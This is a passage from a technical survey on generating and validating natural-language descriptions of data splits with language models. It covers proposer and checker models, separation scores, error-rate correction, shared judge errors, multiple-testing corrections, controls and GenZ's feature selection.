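Label disentanglement is measured by the correlation between the feature's values (zero or one) and the label. A researcher can set a maximum correlation, but Wang and colleagues did not set one, because they wanted to see whether the rest of the procedure would avoid features that restate the label.

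LFD starts with random groups from the two classes, then moves to pairs of similar texts with opposite labels. The proposer writes either a text-matching rule that a program can apply, such as one for "contains a final game score", or a step-by-step reading procedure. Two language models from different companies independently apply the reading procedures to the texts. A candidate that reaches the kappa threshold joins the set only if it improves predictions beyond what the earlier features achieve, which a second paraphrase of the label would barely do.

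Wang and colleagues compared LFD with the Text Bottleneck Model, an earlier method in which a single language model both proposes and applies the concepts. On ten classification tasks, average accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.708 and 0.707, and each method was more accurate on five. A classifier using the full embeddings, which have no readable features, reached 0.782.

The methods differed much more in their descriptions than in their accuracy. On four tasks, the earlier method accepted a concept whose correlation with the label was above 0.60. The worst was "mention of athlete or sports team" for recognising sports news, at 0.94. No LFD feature exceeded 0.59. On all ten tasks, human raters also judged LFD's features to be further from the label.

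For clarity, people applied the descriptions from two tasks to 25 texts each. Average kappa between human raters was:

| Task | LFD | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting sarcasm | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Recognising science and technology news | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Much of LFD's advantage may come from its text-matching rules, which leave little to interpret. On the science and technology task, five LFD features that required reading comprehension had enough human ratings to compare separately. The two language models agreed on these features with an average kappa of 0.75, but people reached only 0.39, below the 0.45 for the earlier method's concepts. Agreement between two models, even from different companies, is therefore weak evidence that people will understand a description the same way. LFD also costs \$5 to \$15 per 1,000 texts, while the earlier method costs \$1 to \$2.

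### When the label is the right answer

A description that only restates the label is unhelpful when the user already knows the label and wants to learn what goes with it. In a comparison of restaurant reviews by star rating, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" predicts the rating well but doesn't identify what went wrong. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) looks for requests that make one image generator, but not another, add some unintended attribute. Its prompt excludes concepts that refer directly to that attribute, which would rule out "asks for smoke" if the attribute were smoke.

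When nobody knows what a split means, or when its label has the wrong name, the user wants the description that matches it most closely. In the SUBJ dataset, "is a quote from a film review" matches the "subjective" class almost perfectly because its creators collected that class from film reviews. A limit of 0.60 on the correlation would have excluded this description, the most informative one, because correlation alone can't distinguish a paraphrase of the label from a new finding.

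A better test is whether writing the description required looking at the items. Zhong and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to rate novelty. For negative airline reviews, "contain more negative language" gets the lowest rating because it is almost certain in advance, while "mention a language barrier with the crew members" gets the highest. "Is a quote from a film review" would pass, since no one would guess it from the word "subjective".

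A description can also restate GenZ's target. If the proposer described a group of houses as "is a luxury home", the checker would in effect have to estimate the price from the listing. The feature might improve the predictions, but it would mostly reflect GPT-4's opinion of the house's value. Leaving the target out of the proposer's prompt makes this less likely, although floor areas and zip codes in the listings are still strong hints about the price.

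### What the proposer already knows

Background knowledge lets the proposer name patterns that the prompt doesn't mention, such as John Williams having scored both *E.T.* and *Return of the Jedi*. The same knowledge can lead it to a familiar explanation that happens to fit. GenZ's description of films that won their lead performer an Academy Award lists *Monster*, *Training Day*, *Monster's Ball* and *Dead Man Walking*, but all four are also dark dramas about crime or punishment. *As Good as It Gets*, a romantic comedy that won both lead awards, and *The Green Mile*, a death-row drama that won neither, would help distinguish the two explanations.

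Training on the task can also produce familiar answers. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues found that their fine-tuned proposer sometimes repeated a description from its training set or built a story around one text. Sample answers in a prompt carry the same risk. The 2023 team included some to show what kind of answer they wanted, and had to confirm that the discoveries they reported weren't copies.

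Telling the proposer the purpose of the comparison helps it stay on the subject. In a blind rating of 400 suggestions for 100 real problems, Zhong and colleagues judged 79% fully relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it didn't. A prompt can include the goal without the expected answer. "Describe differences in topic" narrows the search, but "explain why these films are popular" invites the model to repeat conventional wisdom about popularity. It may be worth running some prompts without a goal, in case the real difference lies outside the stated one.

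### Several candidates, fewer duplicates

The quality of a single description generated from one set of examples depends heavily on luck. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an experiment that generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features of restaurant reviews, using different random examples each time. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best description of each feature and 0.53 for the worst. Together, the best descriptions accounted for 76% of the variation in star ratings on held-out reviews, compared with 61% for the worst.

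Most of the benefit of generating several descriptions came from the first few. Taking the best of three instead of one raised average F1 by 0.04, and taking the best of five added only another 0.01. On speeches from Congress, three descriptions predicted the speaker's party no better than one. Ten answers to the same prompt are less useful than one answer to each of ten prompts with different examples, because an accidental pattern in a single set of examples can influence all ten answers.

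Repeated attempts also produce duplicates. The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues listed one complaint about staff as two discoveries, with "rude and unprofessional" in one and "rude and unhelpful" in the other. If a regression includes both, it splits the effect between them, and each can look unimportant even though rude staff matter a great deal.

A language model can find descriptions that mean the same thing by comparing them in pairs. Zhong and colleagues used a prompt with the answers "yes", "related" and "no" to compare discoveries with known answers, and it would work here too. In their examples, German and "Deutsch" get a "yes", while sport and a team recruiting new members are only "related". Only a "yes" justifies merging two descriptions. A related pair may contain a broad and a narrow version of the same idea, and the checker can find out which fits better.

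Two descriptions can also match the same items but mean different things. If all the English texts in the data are about sport and all the others are not, "is in English" and "is about sport" match the same texts. Merging the two descriptions would hide that the data fit both explanations equally well. It's better to keep both and look for an English text about art, which only the first would match.

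## Checking a description on other items

Several phrases can fit the same ten examples, so each one needs a test on items that had no part in producing it. The basic test has four steps:

1. Assign every held-out item to the positive or the negative group, using its label or the fitted statistical model.
2. Mix the groups, shuffle the items, and have the checker judge whether the description is true of each one. The prompt contains the description and the item but not the group.
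3. Compare how often the checker answers "yes" in the two groups.
4. Read the items on which the checker and the group disagree.

In GenZ, the first step can make the test circular, because an item's posterior normally depends on both the target and the checker's answer. The \$540,000 house in the earlier example ended up in whichever group agreed with the checker. For a test, the posterior must depend only on the target, which means setting the description's error rate back to 0.5.

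Reading the items where the checker and the statistical model disagree takes longer than calculating a score, but it shows what to change. Suppose the description is "has a swimming pool" and the checker rejects three houses in the more expensive group. One listing mentions a lap pool, so the checker made a mistake. Another house has a private beach, so the wording may be too narrow. The third has nowhere to swim and may be overpriced.

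### The separation score

In 2022, Zhong and colleagues defined the separation score, which they called classification accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive item fits the description better than a randomly drawn negative item, with a tie counting as half. If a description is either true or false of each item, the score depends only on the share of positive items it is true of, $p_+$, and the share of negative items it is true of, $p_-$.

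$$S = p_+(1 - p_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_+p_- + (1 - p_+)(1 - p_-)\right] = \frac{1 + p_+ - p_-}{2}$$

If a description is true of 70% of positives and 20% of negatives, it is true of only the positive item in 56% of pairs and of both or neither in 38%. Pairs in the second group count half, so the score is $0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75$.

The 2022 checker took two texts at once and answered questions such as whether sentence A was more positive than sentence B. Because such a checker may tend to answer "yes" whatever the texts are, Zhong and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the texts in each order. They combined the answers so that a checker that always answered "yes" would score exactly 0.5. When a checker judges single items, taking the difference between $p_+$ and $p_-$ gives the same protection, since a tendency to answer "yes" raises both alike.

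The score doesn't depend on group sizes, so it can mislead when the positive group is small. If only 20 of 1,000 items are positive, a description with a score of 0.75 could be true of 14 positives and 196 negatives. If someone used it to search for positive items, 93% of the results would be negative.

### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of false cases it rejects. Suppose both are 90%. Among the positive items, the checker accepts nine-tenths of the 70% that fit and one-tenth of the 30% that don't, for a total of 66%. Among the negatives it accepts 26%. The measured score is $(1 + 0.66 - 0.26)/2 = 0.70$ instead of 0.75.

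Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity on items that people have labelled, then reversing the effect:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the positive group this gives $(0.66 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.70$, and for the negative group $(0.26 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.20$. This takes a fairly large number of labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a measured rate of 30%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled items. They suggest labelling ten true and ten false cases first, then using the error rates from those to decide which kind to label more of.

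A checker whose error rates differ between the groups can create a difference that isn't there, whereas equal error rates can only shrink a real one. Suppose a description is true of 30% of the items in each group. The checker's sensitivity is 0.9 in both groups, but its specificity is 0.7 for the positive items and 0.9 for the negative ones, perhaps because the positive texts are longer and contain more that resembles the description. The checker then accepts 48% of positives and 34% of negatives, so the description scores 0.57 even though it is equally common in both groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that most evaluation systems treat a model's judgements as the truth or apply rough corrections, and that results can be biased when the judge is better on some items than on others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the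 correction above is valid only if sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled items as on the test items. It is therefore safer to label some items from each group and estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

When a property is rare, even an accurate checker can be wrong about most of the items it accepts. If 10 of 512 films have music by John Williams, a checker with 95% sensitivity and specificity would accept nine or ten of them, along with about 25 films without his music. Nearly three-quarters of the accepted films would be errors, even though the checker classifies 95% of all films correctly. For a description like this, it makes sense for a person to check every film it accepts.

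The people who label the items also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing with imperfect human labels measures agreement with the annotator, and that the annotator's errors carry over into the correction.

### How reliable current checkers are

Recent comparisons between language models and people are mostly about grading answers, which is often more subjective than deciding whether a film stars Tom Hanks. These comparisons suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the question. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses from 0 to 3 under detailed criteria, and an expert scored 50 of them without seeing the model's scores. The two agreed on 90% of the 50, with a kappa of 0.79, but with such a small sample the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

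*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compares three model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The models were a reasonable substitute for people in judging whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested an action. They rated about 90% of the explanations as brief enough, more than people did, and the people were never unanimous on brevity. A checker this lenient has low specificity, so a vague description will seem true of nearly everything.

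Using several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), three models looked for mistakes in translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, exactly matched the human reviewer's label on 77.7% of 300 passages, while pairs of models matched each other on 81% to 86%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to share errors, especially if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between language models and *decision models*, which choose from fixed answers instead of generating text. One possible cause is that both kinds read negations and limits on scope too literally.

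Shared errors can make a second checker much less useful. Suppose a description is true of half the items and two checkers are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and both say "yes", the answer is right with probability $0.81/(0.81 + 0.01)$, or about 99%. If they always make the same errors, the probability is still 90%, so the second checker adds nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating accuracy from agreement fail when errors are shared, because they usually assume independent errors.

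A researcher can look for a model's errors without human labels by asking, in separate calls, whether an item "is animated" and whether it "is not animated". If the model accepts both claims, one of those answers must be wrong. The number of such contradictions is a lower limit on the number of errors, because the model can also be consistently wrong.

### One model as proposer and checker

A model that checks its own description might favour it, but the evidence for such a bias is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) finds that, of 20 models, eight favoured their own outputs, nine favoured other models' outputs and three were close to neutral. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), each model tended to prefer its own explanations of why a text was biased. But in *AgentHallu* (2026), a GPT-5 judge did not favour GPT-5's explanations.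 Its average score for them differed from the human average by 0.15 points, about as much as for the other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that detailed criteria don't fully remove the bias, even when judges mark one criterion at a time, and that on two benchmarks it grew with the length of the output.

These results apply only partly here, because the checker judges films or houses rather than the quality of the description. A more direct danger is that the model writing the description and the model checking it share the same factual error. In GenZ's film experiment, both models rely on what they learned in training. If both wrongly learned that John Williams wrote the music for some film, the first may use that film as evidence for the description, and the second may then confirm that the description is true of it. Both models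 come from OpenAI, so their errors may well overlap. Adding each film's credits to the checker's prompt would help more than changing its instructions.

*Skewed Score* (2025) describes a test for self-preference that uses a second grader from another family of models. In a version for descriptions, models A and B, from different families, would each write descriptions and check both sets. Suppose A's descriptions score 0.74 when A checks them and 0.70 when B does, while B's descriptions score 0.70 with either checker. A's descriptions then gain 0.04 from being checked by A. The comparison can't detect errors that both families share, so some human labels are still necessary.

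### The best of many candidates

Even with a perfect checker, the highest score among many candidates is too optimistic. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues generated 60 candidates for each split and scored each on 400 random pairs. Suppose all 60 were worthless and each comparison was like a coin toss. A single score would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/400} = 0.025$. The best of 60 independent scores lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so the expected winner scores

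$$0.5 + 2.3 \times 0.025 \approx 0.56$$

This corresponds to a gap of 12 percentage points between the groups, larger than the real 8-point difference in how often women and men mentioned family in their happy moments.

Drawing more pairs doesn't help if there are few items. With 30 items in each group, the score of an unrelated description that is true of half of all items has a standard deviation of about 0.065, however many pairs the researcher draws. The best of 60 such descriptions would reach about 0.65 by luck.

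The simplest remedy is to divide the items into three sets. The researcher uses the first to find the split and write candidate descriptions, the second to choose one, and the third to score the chosen description once. If that description doesn't distinguish the groups, its expected score on the third set is 0.5. A good description will usually score a little lower there than it did during selection. If the researcher rewrites the description after seeing that score and tests it on the same items again, those items have become part of the selection, and the researcher needs a new set.

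Someone who wants to report several descriptions has to correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% level, a worthless candidate passes if it scores above about 0.54 on 400 pairs. Of 60 such candidates, three will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 95%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required score to about 0.58 and keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. For long lists, researchers often control the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. This is less strict and misses fewer real differences.

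Work on sparse autoencoders often skips this check. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) observes that researchers may compare thousands of features with a task's labels, and that neither reading examples nor scoring descriptions automatically controls the false discovery rate. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that any method that generates hypotheses on a large scale should also test them on that scale. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, a system that does both. It found two to four times as many statistically significant hypotheses as the methods it was compared with, and rejected some false ones that they accepted. ExperiGen also uses rejected hypotheses to generate new ones, so the number of tests includes all the earlier attempts.

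The source of the held-out items also affects the result. When van der Ben and colleagues took their test texts from different collections, the intraclass correlation for telling active texts from silent ones was 0.15 for the smaller language model and 0.41 for the larger. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a feature may have a clear meaning in ordinary prose and none in computer code. But agreement was also poor between two collections of general web text.

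### The 2022 benchmark

The first large test of the whole procedure used the 54 labelled text datasets from the 2022 paper. Zhong and colleagues ran five versions of their system and compared the top five descriptions from each with descriptions that people had written. They rated the matches themselves, without knowing which version had produced which description, and kept the best rating for each dataset:

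| Version | Same meaning | Close | Correlated only | Unrelated | Same or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175B proposer, fine-tuned, with re-ranking | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| 13B proposer, fine-tuned, with re-ranking | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| 13B proposer, untuned, with re-ranking | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| 13B proposer, untuned, without re-ranking | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| Descriptions from the training set only, with re-ranking | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 19% |

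Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. In re-ranking, the checker scored the candidate descriptions and put the best ones first. Re-ranking raised the untuned model's result from 7% to 31%, and fine-tuning on examples of the task raised it to 61%. The last row shows that the tuned models weren't just repeating descriptions from their training. The best version's result was 59% with only the top-ranked description instead of the top five, so it was still useful for a person to choose among the five.

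The checker was a weak point. Zhong and colleagues measured how well it separated the two classes using human-written descriptions. The scores were well below 1, although larger and fine-tuned checkers did better. On the spam messages, the checker was less reliable at spotting a hyperlink than a simple text-matching rule would have been.

These percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the proposer was a version of GPT-3 and the checker had 11 billion parameters. By 2024, Zhong and colleagues were using general-purpose models for both roles without training them for the task, and Jojic and Jojic later did the same. The finding that it helps to test candidates before accepting one still matters. GenZ's published algorithm omits this test. It takes a single answer from the proposer and applies it to every item, so a poor description has to be removed later.

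### Measures that disagree

Researchers have judged descriptions in at least five ways:

| Measure | What it compares the description with |
|---|---|
| Separation score | The two groups |
| Correlation with the model's score | The number the statistical model gives each item, such as a dot product or posterior |
| F1 | The items that fit a known description |
| Similarity of wording | The text of a known description |
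| Gain in prediction | The targets of held-out items |

The separation score and the correlation can rank the same two descriptions in opposite orders. In the earlier sports example, "is about sport" was true of the top three of the four texts, and "is about a match or a player" was true of only the top two. The first description had a higher correlation with the dot products. But if a researcher makes the top two texts the positive group, the second description scores a perfect 1 and the first scores only 0.75. This happens because the cut-off discards the information that the third text's dot product was much closer to those of the first two than to that of the last.

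Similarity of wording and F1 can differ even more. F1 counts the items that fit both descriptions and penalises those that fit only one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{fit both}}{2 \times \text{fit both} + \text{fit only the new one} + \text{fit only the known one}}$$

In 2024, Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate similarity of wording as 1, 0.5 or 0, the scale that Xu and colleagues later used. These are some of the results for the encyclopedia articles in DBPedia:

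| Known topic | Topic found | Wording | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| athlete | sports | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| politics | a political figure | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| company | business and industry | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| artist | music | 0.5 | 0.37 |

"Sports" and "athlete" mean different things, but in this collection nearly every article about sport is about an athlete. In another collection, the two descriptions could apply to quite different articles. "Music" and "artist" get the same rating for wording as "sports" and "athlete", even though they mostly apply to different articles.

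An automatic measure of wording did worse. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues tried BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts. The version of their system that succeeded on 76% of the datasets scored 0.930, and the version that succeeded on 7% scored 0.899. The order was right, but the scores barely reflected the difference in quality. Comparing meanings can also mislead when the known description is wrong. In the SUBJ dataset, "is a plot summary of a film" correctly identified the "objective" class, but the human raters had to mark it as unrelated to the official description.

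How much a description improves prediction depends on how wrong the model was before. Suppose a model's errors are +3 for 12 films and either +1 or −1 for the other 500, and a new description is true of exactly those 12. If all 12 are in a positive group of 256 films, the description is true of 4.7% of the positive group and none of the negative group, so its separation score is only 0.52. Correcting the errors on those 12 films would still remove 18% of the total squared error. A description that repeats an existing input, such as "House has 4 or more bedrooms", can separate the groups well but barely improve prediction.

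When the goal is to name a split, the separation score on fresh items is the most direct measure. F1 is more useful in tests with a known answer, and gain in prediction is best if the description will become a feature in a model.

### GenZ's error rate as a check

GenZ's error rate is a built-in measure of fit that Jojic and Jojic designed to cover both checker mistakes and bad wording. Combining them works for fitting the model, because either problem is a reason to rely less on the checker's answers. But someone trying to fix the problem can't tell from the error rate which one it is. An error rate of 0.25 could mean that GPT-4 misjudges a quarter of the films, which a better checker would help with, or that GPT-4 is right about every film and the description is too narrow, in which case a better checker would change nothing.

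A person can distinguish checker errors from other causes by judging the description on a sample of the disagreements. Suppose the checker and the posteriors clearly disagree on 25 of 100 films, and the person agrees with the checker on 20 of those 25. Then at most five of the disagreements are checker errors. The other 20 come from the description's wording or from noise in the ratings. If those 20 films have something in common, such as being historical films without a war, the wording is the more likely cause.

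The error rate can also be low for a useless description. Suppose 5% of films belong to the positive group and the description is true of a random 3%. The checker's answers and the groups disagree on only about 8% of films, because nearly all films are outside the positive group and don't fit the description. The separation score is 0.5. GenZ's 2% minimum wouldn't remove this description.

A further problem arises if the description has no effect on the prediction, because the target then gives no evidence about the feature and $L_1$ and $L_0$ cancel in equation 11. With an error rate of 0.1, the posterior is 0.9 wherever the checker's answer is "yes" and 0.1 wherever it is "no". The average disagreement between the posterior and the checker's answers is then 0.1, so the update leaves the error rate unchanged. A low error rate is therefore meaningful only alongside a real gain in prediction.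 Comparing the checker's answers with posteriors based on the target alone is a fairer test.

### Controls

A checker can sometimes score well on a test without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test for descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. The checker is given short texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. On Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such tests, the software for a GPT-2 model marked an average of 1.9 tokens in the positive texts and 3.6 in the negative ones. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the negative texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. A second rule, which was not given that number, was fixed in advance and tried on 500 new features. It scored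 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

The language models may not have used this clue. When Chen removed it, one model's accuracy didn't change, and the study doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. But if a rule can reach the same score without using the description, that score is weak evidence that the description is right. A rule could also score well this way on films or houses if the positive items come first in a batch, have longer texts or use a different format.

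Chen proposes two conditions for counting a score as evidence. The checker must do better with the real description than any rule that ignores it, and it must lose that advantage when given another feature's description. On texts without the artificial clues, one checker's predictions correlated with a feature's actual activity at 0.33 when it used the real description and at 0.01 when it used a shuffled one.

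Four controls cover most of the procedure described here:

| Control | What to do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled targets or labels | Give each item the target or label of another, then repeat everything, including the split | No separation or gain in prediction on fresh items |
| Random groups | Divide an arbitrary sample in half and ask the proposer what separates the halves | A score near 0.5 on fresh items |
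| Swapped descriptions | Have the checker use a description written for a different split | A lower score than with the real description |
| Planted difference | Build two groups that differ in a known way | The proposer finds the difference |

Shuffling the targets is the strictest of these checks for GenZ. The statistical model will still divide the training items in a way that reduces its errors, and the proposer will still produce a plausible phrase, so only the result on fresh items shows that there was nothing to find. If there were nothing to find in the real data either, it would beat all of 19 shuffled runs one time in 20. Random groups take less computation because they need no refitting, and Xu and colleagues used them as their baseline. Chen cites two studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, or given random directions, scored nearly as well as ordinary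 ones. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything describable.

Planting a known difference tests whether the procedure can succeed at all. A researcher could assemble two groups of texts in which 70% of one and 20% of the other mention a pet, then lower the 70% in steps to see when the proposer stops finding the difference. Without this control, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues used known descriptions in this way in their 2024 tests.

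### Looking for counterexamples

Random held-out items resemble the items that produced the description, so they may not include a case that would prove it wrong. Researchers can also look for such cases deliberately. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had taken such features to represent reasoning.

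The first test took a few of the words or phrases that a feature responds to most strongly and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model and data, this noticeably raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features. For each feature in a sample of the rest, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature was responding to, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 features in this test met the standard for a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

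Ma and colleagues set a strict standard. The search could stop after three successes of each kind, and even a description that is right 95% of the time could fail if a language model had ten rounds to find exceptions. Running the same search on features with a known meaning would show how often it rejects a correct description. Their results still rule out the simple claim that any of these features is active when, and only when, a text contains reasoning.

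*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the idea to explanations of a language model's behaviour. An investigating model proposes a cause, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. The paper counts a claimed effect as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 or less. It uses these measurements as its standard because the written explanations, though often compelling, are likely to be partly wrong.

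*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes three common faults in choosing new items: changing only one thing at a time, which misses combinations; making edits that produce incoherent text; and moving so far from the original that the answer depends on other knowledge. It instead uses existing items that differ from the original in only a few recorded features.

To test two rival descriptions of groups of films, a researcher can find existing films that fit only one of the descriptions, then calculate each film's group from its ratings. For texts, a language model can write new cases, but these are useful for testing the split only if the statistical model can assign them to a group. A spam classifier can do this for any message, but a model that groups texts by readers' ratings can't assign a new text to a group until someone has rated it.

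### Where people are still needed

Human judgement is most valuable when the meaning of a description is unclear. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues noted that people from different social backgrounds disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, so there may be no single correct answer. A researcher should put descriptions like "is offensive" or "has a dated bathroom" through the kappa test with human annotators before measuring anything else.

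For clearer descriptions, people can concentrate on a sample of the items. To estimate the checker's accuracy, they can choose some items from each group before anyone sees its answers. They can then add the disagreements and the rare "yes" answers. They shouldn't see an item's group or the checker's answer while judging it, because a person who knows that a film is in the positive group may find a reason why the description fits it.

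When a description passes the test, people still have to decide whether it suits their purpose. The spam messages did contain more links, but someone had to decide whether a classifier should rely on that. If the consequences are serious, as with a rule that blocks messages from real users, a person should read many of the affected items even when the separation score is high.

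## Adding, revising and removing descriptions

A description that passes its test usually accounts for only part of a pattern. GenZ needed nine descriptions to predict the numbers from 0 to 511, and its film model ended with 27. The checker's answers for each description form a column of zeros and ones, with one entry per item, and the statistical model gives each column a weight. Zhong and colleagues (2024) give the example of "is in English" with a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" with a weight of 3. Together, these descriptions separate a French match report (3), an English match report (−2) and an English recipe (−5), which neither could do alone.

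GenZ instead gives the weight to the hidden feature and treats the checker's answer as evidence about that feature. During training, the target is also evidence about the feature and can outweigh the answer. A new film has no ratings yet, so the model has to rely on the checker's answer.

### How far the model trusts a description

The error rate determines how much the checker's answer counts. After each round of fitting, GenZ re-estimates it with equation 14 of the paper:

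$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|h_i^t - q_i^t\right|$$

$T$ is the number of items, $q_i^t$ is the posterior of item $t$, and $h_i^t$ is the checker's answer, 0 or 1.

For example, the ratings alone might give five of ten films a posterior of 0.9 and the other five a posterior of 0.1. The checker's answer matches the more likely group for eight films and contradicts it for two. The probability that the answer is wrong is 0.1 for each of the eight and 0.9 for each of the two, so the first estimate of the error rate is $(0.8 + 1.8)/10 = 0.26$. Because this estimate is below 0.5, the checker's answers now pull the posteriors toward them, which lowers the next estimate to 0.18. If the rest of the model stays fixed, the estimate settles at 0.125.

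At that value, a "yes" multiplies the odds of the positive group by $0.875/0.125 = 7$, and a "no" divides them by 7. The table shows how the result depends on the number of contradictions. The last column is for a film that the ratings place in the positive group with probability 0.9 and the checker rejects.

| Contradictions in ten films | First estimate | Final error rate | Effect of a "yes" on the odds | Posterior of the rejected film |
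|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.125 | × 7 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | × 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.375 | × 1.7 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | × 1 | 0.90 |

With five contradictions, the checker's answers have no effect. With one contradiction, the error rate falls to zero, because posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1 already imply that the ratings misplace about one film in ten. The checker's answer then overrides the ratings completely, which is a lot of trust to base on ten films. A minimum error rate, such as 0.01, would prevent this. When the target has many numbers and the posteriors are close to 0 or 1, the error rate stays near the plain share of contradictions.

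Jojic and Jojic considered using the language model's own confidence as the error rate, but they point out that this would only measure its confidence in its judgement. The model can have very high confidence that a film isn't a historical war film even when "historical war film" is the wrong description of the split.

### Removing and adding in GenZ

Later descriptions can make earlier ones unnecessary, so GenZ also removes features. Algorithm 3 chooses which one to drop:

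1. Calculate how well the full model fits the training items, using the lower bound on the log probability of their targets.
2. Leave out one feature, refit everything else for a set number of rounds, and calculate the bound again.
3. Put the feature back and repeat step 2 for each of the others.
4. Remove the feature whose absence lowers the bound least, then refit the model.

The refitting in step 2 lets the remaining features compensate for the one left out. Suppose a model contains both "came out before 1995" and "came out in 1995 or later". Leaving out either one doesn't raise the loss, because the other provides the same information. Calculating all the losses once and deleting the two features with the smallest losses would therefore remove the release date altogether. GenZ avoids this by running Algorithm 3 again for each removal, because leaving out the second feature does raise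 the loss once the first is gone.

Algorithm 4 combines adding and removing features. In each cycle it adds several features one at a time, each from a new split, then runs Algorithm 3 several times. It stops when the set of features no longer changes, when the bound improves by less than a chosen amount, or after a maximum number of cycles. For the houses and films, Jojic and Jojic ran 10 to 20 cycles, each adding five features and removing two. They also discarded any description that was true of less than 2% or more than 98% of the data.

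Without that last rule, 10 cycles would leave 30 features and 20 cycles would leave 60. The published lists have 27 features for the films and 23 for the houses, so either the rule removed several more or the lists come from before the end of a run. Jojic and Jojic report that the number of features generally grew and then levelled off.

Descriptions can overlap without being redundant. Four of the film features concern release dates: before 1970, before 1995, from 1995 to 2000, and 2004 to 2005. Together they divide the films into five periods, and the linear model can give each its own correction. Removing any one feature would merge two periods.

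Because GenZ revises a description only by removing it and adding another from a new split, the replacement may concern something else entirely.

### The loop from 2024

The method that Zhong and colleagues published in 2024 keeps the number of descriptions fixed and replaces them one at a time. It starts by fitting a vector for each description, as explained earlier, and putting each vector into words. It then repeats these steps:

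1. Set each description's feature to zero in turn, refit the weights, and find the description whose absence harms the fit least.
2. Replace that description with a new vector, which starts as the embedding of a random text, and fit the vector while the other descriptions stay as they are.
3. Put the vector into words as before, and keep the five candidates that correlate best with it.
4. Try each candidate in the full statistical model, along with the old description, and keep whichever fits best.

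Fitting the vector after the removal directs the search to what the other descriptions leave unexplained. Step 4 includes the old description among the candidates, so a replacement can't make the fit worse. GenZ lacks this safeguard. However, the 2024 loop can get stuck. If step 4 keeps the old description, it will still be the least useful one in the next round, so the loop will try to replace it again. Progress then depends on a different random start or sample of texts.

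Zhong and colleagues tested the loop on collections with known descriptions. For clustering, they took 2,048 texts from each of five collections, with between 4 and 21 topics. For the time series, they used news articles whose topics, places and languages became more and less common over time. For classification, they defined 20 classes of news articles, each by a topic, a place and a language. The scores are F1 averages:

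| Version | Clustering | Time series | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, ten rounds of refinement | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Random candidates instead of a fitted vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| No refinement | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
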